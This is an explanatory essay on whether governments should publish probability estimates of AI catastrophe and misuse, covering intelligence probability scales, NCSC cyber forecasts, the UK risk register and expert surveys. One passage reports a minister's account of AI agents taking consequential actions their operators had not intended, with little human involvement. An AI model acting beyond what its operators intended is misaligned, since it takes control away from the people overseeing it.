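# Should governments publish probability estimates of AI catastrophe and misuse?

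## What is an official probability estimate?

An official probability estimate is a government body's statement of how likely something is to happen or to be true. Governments make many of them. Britain's national risk register rates the likelihood of pandemics, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks in bands from 1 to 5, and intelligence agencies attach terms such as "likely" or "remote chance" to much of what they tell ministers about other countries. Such estimates are rarer for AI. Officials have put probability words on some kinds of AI misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. They have seldom done so for AI catastrophe, meaning very large harm from AI. A catastrophe could result from misuse or from loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is difficult or impossible.

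Whether governments should publish such estimates depends partly on how good the estimates can be and partly on how readers, investors and other governments respond to them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has already published probability estimates of AI misuse. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, says that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks is "unlikely" by 2027. On the NCSC's scale, that means a probability of roughly 25 to 35 percent.

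### A degree of belief

A probability for a one-off event is a degree of belief. It measures how strongly the person making the estimate expects the event, given what they know, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Most familiar percentages are frequencies, such as the chance of a house fire, which an insurer works out by counting houses and fires. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, which have never happened, or for the years to 2027, which will happen only once. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is 30 percent should think 30 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Two sensible people may reach different probabilities because they have seen different evidence or weigh the same evidence differently.

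A degree of belief can also concern something already settled. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), British analysts use the same probability words whether an event will occur, is occurring or has occurred. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent imagined a briefing officer who points to a new airfield on a map and calls it "almost certainly" military. Whether the airfield is military is already a fact, but the officer's evidence, such as the military aircraft parked there, makes him only about 90 percent sure of it. The officer then adds that the other country will "probably" lengthen the runways eventually. Spying may not settle that question, because the country's rulers may not have decided yet. Estimates of AI catastrophe mostly resemble the forecast about the runways,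 because they depend on what companies, governments and criminals will choose to do, often with systems that nobody has built yet.

A single outcome rarely proves a probability estimate wrong. If fully automated attacks arrive by 2027, an analyst who put the chance at 30 percent may still have judged well, because events with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten. The proper test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and it requires many estimates.

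### The event, the period and the assumptions

A minister who reads that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent learns very little without also knowing whether a thousand deaths would count or only a billion, what date the estimate runs to, and whether it assumes that governments will keep their current policies or intervene.

Each of these can change the estimate a lot even when the underlying belief stays the same. The threshold matters because the chance of at least a million deaths can never be higher than the chance of at least a thousand. The period matters because risk accumulates. If the risk were a steady 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 percent, and over thirty years about 26 percent. Two experts who agree completely could therefore give estimates of 1 percent and 26 percent if one meant a single year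 and the other meant thirty.

Assumptions are harder to keep in view. A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else holds, such as rapid AI progress. To get from there to an overall probability, the forecaster has to add up the cases, each weighted by its own chance:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid progress) × P(catastrophe, given rapid progress) + P(no rapid progress) × P(catastrophe, given no rapid progress)

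In an invented example, rapid progress has a 30 percent chance of happening, and the risk is 20 percent if it happens and 1 percent if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 6.7 percent. A newspaper that printed the 20 percent without its condition would overstate the overall risk about threefold. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has faced this problem for decades. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) advised authors to consider judging the certainty of a cause and of its effect independently, and warned them that certainty about the cause may be low.

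The NCSC's assessment, though careful, does only part of this. In one key judgement, the analysts assume "a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations" and give a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. They state the assumption and the period, though "by 2027" could mean the first day of that year or the last. But they define the event too loosely, because they don't specify which systems or how much more vulnerable. Elsewhere they write that "technical surprise is likely", which nobody could ever mark right or wrong.

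### Probability and confidence

Intelligence analysts usually report their analytic confidence alongside the probability, which is a rating of how good the basis for the judgement is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after examining the information they have, how rigorously they have tested it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also briefly state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where they can, what would reduce it.

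A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University (NIU) gives a made-up example: "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgment". Two teams of analysts could both arrive at "probably", one from a dozen independent sources and the other from a single intercepted message. Their probabilities would be the same, but one more message could reverse the second team's estimate while barely changing the first's. A general deciding whether to move troops tonight or wait for news would therefore want to know which team made the estimate.

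The probability and confidence ratings are not fully independent. The NIU paper changes the example to show this, and argues that it would be nonsense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade. Near-certainty requires good grounds, so anyone who lacks them should give a less extreme probability.

American officials found that readers confused how likely an event is with how confident analysts are in their judgment, and a rule now requires analysts to keep the two apart. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), was published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, and it binds all of them. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We assess with high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule. Analysts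 can comply by giving the odds in one sentence and describing the evidence in another.

According to the NIU account, the rule grew out of complaints. Analysts gave confidence levels without explaining them in the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, which proved badly wrong, and in 2004 Congress demanded that agencies express uncertainty properly. Senior readers remained confused, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered separate statements for the most important products. The 2015 directive adopted this requirement. The NIU account found that agencies still disagreed afterward about what a confidence level measured, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

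IPCC authors rate confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", according to how much evidence there is, how consistent it is, and how far experts agree. The rating should not be read as a probability. They normally assign a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. Where a process is poorly understood or cannot be measured, Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors to leave out the confidence level too and describe only the evidence and the agreement. A British or American analyst, by contrast, may give a probability and then rate confidence in it as low. An AI catastrophe has no precedent and an uncertain mechanism, so a strict reader of the IPCC guidance would probably not give a likelihood for it.

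### The "serious possibility" of 1951

The practice of fixing what probability words mean goes back to a misunderstanding that Kent described in his essay. In March 1951 the Office of National Estimates, the part of the CIA that drafted joint forecasts for the US government, issued a forecast on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. About twenty specialists had worked hard on the text, which concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

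A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he and his colleagues had had in mind. About 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, Kent replied. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean something far lower. Kent then went round the members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording. The lowest had been thinking of 20 to 80 and the highest of 80 to 20, with the rest spread in between. (No invasion came in 1951, which does not show who was right.)

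Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but soon saw that neither their evidence nor the English language could support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and kept five grades: "almost certain" (93 ± 6 percent), "probable" (75 ± 12 percent), "chances about even" (50 ± 10 percent), "probably not" (30 ± 10 percent), and "almost certainly not" (7 ± 5 percent). They left "possible" off this scale. Analysts were to use it only when something mattered but nobody could put odds on it, and never with a modifier, because Kent and Foster wanted to eliminate phrases like "serious possibility."

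Kent never got the chart adopted. Some colleagues laughed at it. Others, whom he called the "poets", said he was giving language a bogus precision and that many readers would take only a general impression from a text, however precise its wording. Kent admitted they had a point about readers, and wrote that he deplored it.

### Three official scales

Governments have since sided with Kent, at least in their written guidance. Britain's intelligence profession uses an official table, the probability yardstick, that ties each probability word to a percentage range. Directive 203 contains a scale with two interchangeable sets of probability words. Its text dates from January 2015, and later technical amendments did not change the scale. The IPCC's 2010 guidance also includes a likelihood scale. All three scales have seven steps.

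| UK probability yardstick | US Directive 203 | IPCC likelihood scale |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
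| Likely, or probable: about 55–75% | Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The British bands have six gaps between them, which together take up about 30 of the 100 percentage points. No term covers 7 percent, for example, or 22 or 52. Even odds fall into a gap because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 percent and "likely" starts at about 55. An analyst whose estimate lies in a gap has to move it up or down. The gaps may spare analysts arguments over whether 20 percent is "highly unlikely" or "unlikely", and the ranges are only approximate anyway. But the gaps make it harder for readers to recover the analyst's opinion from the word. Kent's chart also had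 gaps, at 12 to 20 percent and 60 to 63 percent.

The bands on the American scale touch, so an estimate of exactly 20 percent can take either of two labels. The scale has no term for anything below 1 percent or above 99 percent. IPCC terms overlap on purpose, and the IPCC treats their boundaries as fuzzy. A 95 percent chance is both "very likely" and "likely", because "likely" covers everything from 66 percent up. IPCC writers may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

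As a result, the same word can mean different things in different countries. An American analyst may call a 40 percent chance "unlikely". A British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban, though it now has a range attached. An IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". If several countries issued a joint statement on AI risk, they would have to say whose definition of "unlikely" they were using.

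The lowest band is the most troublesome for AI catastrophe. On the British yardstick, "remote chance" covers both 5 percent and one in a hundred thousand. For an event that would kill a million people, the expected toll (probability times deaths) is 50,000 at 5 percent and 10 at one in a hundred thousand. A government would respond very differently to those two risks. Mastrandrea and colleagues recognized this general problem and urged authors to report on unlikely but extreme outcomes, with numbers wherever possible.

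The UK government says it expresses probabilities in words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look more precise than it is. Under IPCC guidance, authors with enough information should prefer a range such as 90 to 95 percent over words. Each approach makes sense for the evidence that body usually has. Neither approach shows whether readers understand the words as intended, but experiments have tested this directly.

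Analysts do not always follow the scales, either. Under the common standards of Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, or PHIA, they should use the yardstick and explain any other probability language. In the United States, a former analyst recalled in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the framework in Directive 203. This is one person's memory, not a count, but it fits the confusion over confidence levels reported in the NIU paper. The former analyst would cut the directive's seven bands to four.

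### State AI safety institutes

Like intelligence agencies, state AI safety institutes might issue official estimates of AI risk. These are government bodies that test advanced AI and advise on its risks. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described Britain's as the first "state-backed organisation" to work on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. It is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its staff test leading AI systems before and after release, study how to make them safer, and brief policymakers in Britain and allied governments. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

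The American counterpart, which is much smaller, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, the federal standards agency within the Commerce Department, describes it under its new name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. That matters because an estimate is less useful to outsiders if they suspect that politicians influenced it.

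These institutes mostly produce evidence about capability, such as whether a model can find flaws in software. Turning that evidence into a probability of harm requires further judgements about who would get hold of the model, what they would want, and how well the defences would hold. An institute that wanted to publish the result would also have to choose its wording. Directive 203 does not cover the American centre, which is not an intelligence agency.

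### Four possible answers

A government that has an estimate of AI catastrophe or misuse, or could make one, can do four things with it.

A government can publish numbers, for example a 3 percent chance that an AI-caused event kills at least a million people by the end of 2035, assuming no new policy. Everyone reads the same figure, whatever their language, and if an institute publishes enough forecasts, anyone can check its calibration later. The danger is that readers take a judgement for a measurement, which is the reason British officials give for using words. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages for its judgements, with letters for its confidence in the sources. It later discontinued the pilot, though some of its later products still carried numbers.

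A government can publish an estimate in words tied to ranges of probability, as the NCSC does for AI and cyberattacks. The British public has also seen this language in the assessments of the war in Ukraine that Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, posted on Twitter. Its *communicating probability* explains to those readers the yardstick, the table that matches each word to a range. Words suit rough judgements, but they work only if the reader knows the table. The existing tables are also coarsest near zero, where the probability of an AI catastrophe may well lie.

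A government can also publish evidence without probabilities, reporting what the tests found, how strong the findings are and how far experts agree. IPCC authors do this when they understand a process too poorly to say more. Kent used "possible" without a modifier for the same purpose, to alert readers to something that deserved a contingency plan even though nobody could give the odds. This approach avoids false precision, but it leaves each reader to guess the odds privately. Kent's colleagues on the Board, who had the same evidence, gave odds ranging from 20 to 80 percent.

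Finally, a government can keep its estimates internal. Officials may write more frankly for a few ministers than for publication, and markets and foreign governments cannot react to a figure they never see. But the public cannot check the figure or hold anyone to it. Secrecy also does not make an estimate clearer. The small circle of officials who received the 1951 forecast read it closely and still misjudged what its authors meant. A government can also combine these approaches, for example by giving numbers to ministers and words or evidence to everyone else.

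## What do governments publish about AI risk now?

The British government already uses a mix of approaches for AI risk. The National Cyber Security Centre describes the likelihood of AI-enabled cyberattacks in words, and the Cabinet Office gives percentage bands for severe cyberattacks, whether or not the attackers use AI. The science ministry keeps a third document, which covers loss of control. Officials have been much more willing to estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack on a water company than of an AI system escaping its operators' control.

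### Cyberattacks from 2024 to 2027

In January 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covers the following two years. It says AI will "almost certainly" (about 95 percent or more) increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. It also says AI will "likely" (about 55 to 75 percent) add to the threat from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. It rates more advanced uses of AI as "unlikely" (about 25 to 35 percent) before 2025.

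The analysts also graded how much AI would help three kinds of attacker with five tasks, on a scale from "minimal" to "significant" uplift. Novices stood to gain most from help with phishing, because AI could write convincing messages without the spelling mistakes that often give them away. Organised crime groups would get only minimal help with malware. For the most capable states, the grade for malware was a probability, a "realistic possibility of uplift", so the table mixed the size of an effect with its likelihood.

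In May 2025, the NCSC extended its forecast to 2027 and shifted its emphasis from tricking people to breaking software. It thought it "highly likely" (about 80 to 90 percent) that the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws in code. It saw only a "remote chance" (up to about 5 percent) that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It therefore expected that there would "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that kept pace with the threat and a large proportion that didn't.

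The key judgements at the top of the two assessments contain fourteen probability terms, nine of which are "almost certainly". Such forecasts are hard to get wrong, since few people would have doubted that AI would make attacks more effective. Readers learn more from a 30 percent forecast on a disputed question than from a 95 percent forecast on a settled one. The most informative judgement may be the 25 to 35 percent chance of fully automated attacks, which appears only in the body of the 2025 assessment. In the next sentence, the analysts dropped the uncertainty and wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", which rules out full automation.

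### Checking the forecasts

The two-year period covered by the 2024 assessment ended in January 2026. The period covered by the 2025 assessment is almost over too, if "by 2027" means the start of that year. The forecasts are still hard to score, mostly because of how the analysts defined the events.

| Judgement | Term and range | Obstacle to marking it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain: about 95% or more | Totals of incidents do not show AI's share |
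| 2024: AI contributes to the ransomware threat | Likely: about 55–75% | Any contribution would count, however small |
| 2024: more advanced uses of AI arrive before 2025 | Unlikely: about 25–35% | "More advanced" has no clear threshold |
| 2025: everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance: up to about 5% | Very little, since one large group without access would settle it |
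| 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely: about 25–35% | "Advanced" has no definition, and victims may not know whether a person was steering |

The limited evidence on the first judgement supports it. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC thought attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" to research victims, develop exploits, write basic malware and process stolen data, but this is another judgement from the same agency, not a count. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC had managed 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. Without a comparable figure from before 2024, or a split between attacks with and without AI, we can't tell from this number whether the forecast came true.

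Other judgements concern secrets. In 2024 the analysts judged it a "realistic possibility" (about 40 to just under 50 percent) that some highly capable states already held enough malware to train an AI model to write code that security filters would miss. Spies may since have found out whether this was true, but the public has no way to check.

The most interesting forecast still unresolved is the one about full automation. In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators hadn't intended. The agents worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement and decided how to do their tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such cases. The NCSC might not count these incidents as attacks, because nobody had set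 out to attack anyone, but its assessment is unclear about whether an attack needs a human attacker.

Narayan also cited AISI tests showing that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would become sixteen times as long over the forecast's twenty months, from May 2025 to January 2027. The newest models were substantially ahead of that trend. In December 2026 the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. This evidence doesn't prove that a fully automated advanced attack has taken place, but it does suggest that a forecast covering nearly two years can become outdated well before it expires.

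The 2024 assessment was also limited by its assumption of "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", meaning systems that would transform society, such as AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Its analysts advised readers to keep the assumption under review. The forecast was therefore conditional, and it left out the case that matters most to anyone worried about catastrophe. Ministers have since stopped ruling that case out. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, Narayan (2026) said the government was preparing for emerging risks "including the possibility of very rapid progress". He used "possibility" without a modifier or odds, as Kent wanted analysts to do.

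### How the National Risk Register works

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It describes 89 risks, from terrorism to wildfires. Officials wrote it for emergency planners, businesses and academics rather than the general public.

For each risk, officials first write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk after excluding highly unlikely variations. They then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. They convert this probability to a score from 1 to 5.

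| Score | Chance within the period | Matching term on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely |
| 5 | Above 25% | Anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

This scale suits rare disasters much better than the yardstick because it splits "remote chance" into three bands. The lowest band still has no lower limit, so one in a thousand and one in a million get the same score. At the top, 26 percent and 99 percent also share a score, which officials accept because they regard all the risks in the assessment as fairly unlikely. To close the gaps in the yardstick, officials widened "highly unlikely" from its usual 10 to 20 percent to 5 to 25 percent.

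The method would be poorly suited to assessing AI catastrophe. Officials discount highly unlikely variations of a risk before they estimate anything, and an AI system killing millions of people might be one of them. The impact scale also gives its top fatality score to any event with more than 1,000 deaths, so 2,000 deaths and 2 million deaths score the same.

Malicious acts need a different procedure, since past frequencies say little about what an attacker will do next. Officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into one percentage. The register contains no formula for this. A simple version would multiply three probabilities:

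P(successful attack) = P(someone tries) × P(they are capable, given that they try) × P(the target is vulnerable, given a capable attempt)

Suppose the three factors are 50, 40 and 30 percent. Multiplying them gives 6 percent, which scores 4. An analyst who put each factor ten points lower would get 2.4 percent, which scores 3, and one who put each ten points higher would get 12 percent. Modest disagreements about the factors thus produce a fivefold disagreement about the result. AI makes the problem worse, because a model that turns a novice into a capable attacker may also find the weak point in the target. In that case, an analyst who underrates the model will set two of the three factors too low.

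The different periods also distort comparisons. Officials plot accidents and attacks on one chart to allow what they call "like-for-like comparison". But if the rate stayed constant, an attack with a 12 percent chance in two years would have about a 27 percent chance in five, which would raise its score from 4 to 5. Malicious risks therefore look smaller relative to floods and pandemics than they would if all were assessed over the same period.

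Officials keep some details secret by grouping the most sensitive risks and publishing only the average for each group. In the 2025 edition, cyberattacks on infrastructure formed one such group, with a 5 to 25 percent chance and a "moderate" impact. Readers can't tell whether one attack in the group was far more likely than the others. For risks with their own page, officials publish a chart with lines showing the uncertainty around each score.

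### AI as a chronic risk

AI itself doesn't go through this procedure. The 2025 register lists "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous challenge that erodes the economy, communities, the national way of life or national security. Officials gave chronic risks no likelihood. They argued that the usual probabilistic methods work less well for systemic and enduring problems, and used "futures and systems thinking" instead. The analysis was classified at first, but the UK government has since published it as *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 risks in seven themes, including AI.

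The argument is sound for some effects of AI. Misinformation, like climate change, is ongoing, so it makes no sense to estimate the chance that it "happens". But officials also wrote in the register that advances in AI have implications for acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and shut down a power grid, that would be an acute event. Calling AI a chronic risk is no reason not to estimate the likelihood of that happening.

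Loss of control doesn't fit clearly into either of the register's two categories, so officials would have to decide which procedure to use. It could begin as an accident, which they would assess over five years with a model based on data, although there are few data. It could also involve an AI system that works against the people trying to stop it, in which case the questions about intent, capability and vulnerability would apply to the system itself.

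In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office without saying yes or no. He noted that the 2025 register mentions AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no likelihoods from that register and did not say whether officials had tried to estimate them or whether the public could read it.

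### The July 2026 edition

The government's new register, published on 14 July 2026, contains seven new risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). The announcement named five: interference in the democratic process, a "digital resilience failure", and cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office linked the cyberattacks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. It presented AI as something that makes other risks worse, and none of the five is a scenario in which humans lose control of AI.

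Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that the new scores give all three cyberattacks a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a "moderate" impact, which allows for up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. A digital outage has a likelihood ranging from 1 percent to more than 25 percent, which covers three of the five bands, and an impact ranging from moderate to catastrophic.

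The three new attacks have the same likelihood and impact scores as the averaged group of infrastructure attacks had in 2025, but the risk may still have changed. A likelihood could rise from 6 to 24 percent and stay in the 5 to 25 percent band, so a register built this way might not show even a fourfold increase due to AI. The scores also cover every attack of a given kind, so a reader can't work out how much of the likelihood is due to AI.

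The Cabinet Office described the register as a planning tool that is "not intended to be a prediction of future events". That description fits the scenarios, which officials choose for their severity, better than it fits the percentages, since most people would call a stated chance of something happening within two years a prediction. The disclaimer may still help if it stops readers from treating a worst case as the expected one.

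### From assessments to headlines

In July, the British government called a severe attack on a water company "highly unlikely" in its risk register. By November, the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, had said Britain was "likely" to face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. Both can be true, because Horne was talking about attacks of any severity, while the register scores one specific attack at its worst plausible scale. A reader could not tell this from the two probability words alone.

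Two headlines about the NCSC's forecast of AI attacks left out the word "likely". In June, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, the defence think tank where Horne had given a lecture, reported the NCSC's judgement that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. The NCSC's November press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), described the country in its headline as "facing" AI-powered attacks within two years. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) kept "likely" in its summary but used "will face" in its headline. On the yardstick, "likely" means there is still about a 25 to 45 percent chance that the attacks don't happen.

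Press reports can also understate an official estimate. In 2025 the NCSC wrote that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027. Tech Monitor reported that this would "likely" happen, which lowered the probability from at least 95 percent to between 55 and 75 percent. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the assessment, went further than the analysts and said that AI "is going to" increase the frequency and intensity of attacks.

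Ministers also use "likely" without an accompanying assessment. On 12 October 2026 Narayan gave a speech on AI risks, and the next day the technology site TechRadar ran the headline *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026). The headline does not specify when, on what scale or whose defences. If any breach of any organisation counts, "likely" is far too weak, given 200 incidents around critical infrastructure in five months. The word is alarming if the minister meant a national disaster, because it implies a probability well above the register's 5 to 25 percent. The Cabinet Office was more careful in its press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said that the consequences of failures or malicious use "could become far more serious", and it listed loss of control among the risks that new legal protections might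 address.

The NCSC's analysts have kept to the yardstick's vocabulary. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in the NCSC's annual review, says AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors and "unlikely" to change their basic goals. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the projections to 2028. The AI Security Institute (2026) also wrote to the prime minister, and Downing Street published the letter on 30 November.

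### Other governments and AI companies

Other governments have said less about likelihood. PRIA's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary on the American intelligence agencies' yearly public report, notes that the agencies described AI and quantum computing as central to strategic competition. That description gives no odds of harm, but the commentator still expected it to strengthen the case for export controls and industrial spending.

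New Zealand's cyber agency has described the same danger as Britain's NCSC, but more bluntly. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warns that malicious actors "will" be able to use newly found flaws to exploit systems faster and on a larger scale than ever before. The British agency would have written "almost certainly" or "highly likely". The New Zealand wording is easier to read, but readers can't tell from it whether the agency was 80 or 99 percent sure.

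On 22 June 2026, Britain, New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United States issued a joint warning about AI. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the five countries said advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk for businesses and governments over the coming months. The British and American probability ranges for "likely" are nearly the same, so the choice of scale makes little difference here.

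The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, addresses the larger question of loss of control. It sets out the evidence and reports that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are, but it gives no probability of its own. With so many governments supporting the report, this may be the most that everyone involved would agree to.

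AI companies now publish risk ratings too, and their wording raises the same problems. As of July 2026, Anthropic gave a rating of "low" to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that the models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The British, American and IPCC likelihood scales do not include "low", so readers cannot use them to convert the rating into a percentage.

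## Are estimates of AI catastrophe reliable enough to publish?

Researchers outside government have been more willing than officials to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. Since 2025, three panels of experts have estimated the likelihood of serious harm from AI, with results ranging from 0.08 percent to 62 percent. Much of that range exists because the questions differ in how much harm counts, over what period and under what assumptions.

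### Three expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June. The institute's standing panel, LEAP, includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The panellists estimated the chance of a fairly small disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and of one that kills more than 10 percent of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years. For the larger disaster, they considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

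*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10 percent, assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards.

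In Australia, 64 experts in fields such as AI, law and national security estimated the chance that each of five threats from AI would cause more than nine deaths or A$20 million in costs in the country within five years. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) explains that the organisers borrowed the method behind Britain's risk register.

| Panel | Event | Period | Estimate |
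|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (median) | An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP experts (median) | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid |
| LEAP experts (median) | The same | By 2050 | 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid |
| LEAP experts (median) | The same | By 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
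| Delphi panel (mean) | AI weapons and cyberattacks cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar intangible harm | 2025–2030 | 21%, or 12% with cost-effective safeguards |
| Australian panel | Wider access to dangerous capabilities causes more than nine deaths or A$20 million in costs | Five years from 2025 | 40–50% |
| Australian panel | Loss of control causes the same level of harm | Five years from 2025 | 10–20% |

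### How far the definition drives the number

The LEAP figures give the cleanest comparison because the same panel answered both questions. For 2050, the experts' estimate is 62 percent for the smaller disaster and between 1 and 5 percent for the larger one. A newspaper could fairly report either that experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not or that they think one is very unlikely.

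The financial threshold can matter as much as the death toll, since an AI-driven failure could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues originally planned to count losses above $10 billion as catastrophic. During pilot testing they realised that some of the risks on their list already cost more than that every year, so they raised the threshold to $100 billion. With the lower figure, some "catastrophes" would have been certain because they were already happening. But the next level down still stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell into no category.

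Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with those of forecasting tournaments that counted only disasters with at least 800 million deaths. The forecasters gave such disasters probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The Delphi panel's estimate of 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks is at least 60 times as high.

Definitions can't explain all of that gap, though. The LEAP experts who gave 62 percent by 2050 also thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15 percent by 2031 for an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure for a single category of risk, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Its definition was broader in other ways, since it included intangible harms and didn't require a single event. The Delphi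 experts also rated only the risks they knew best, and some had volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts.

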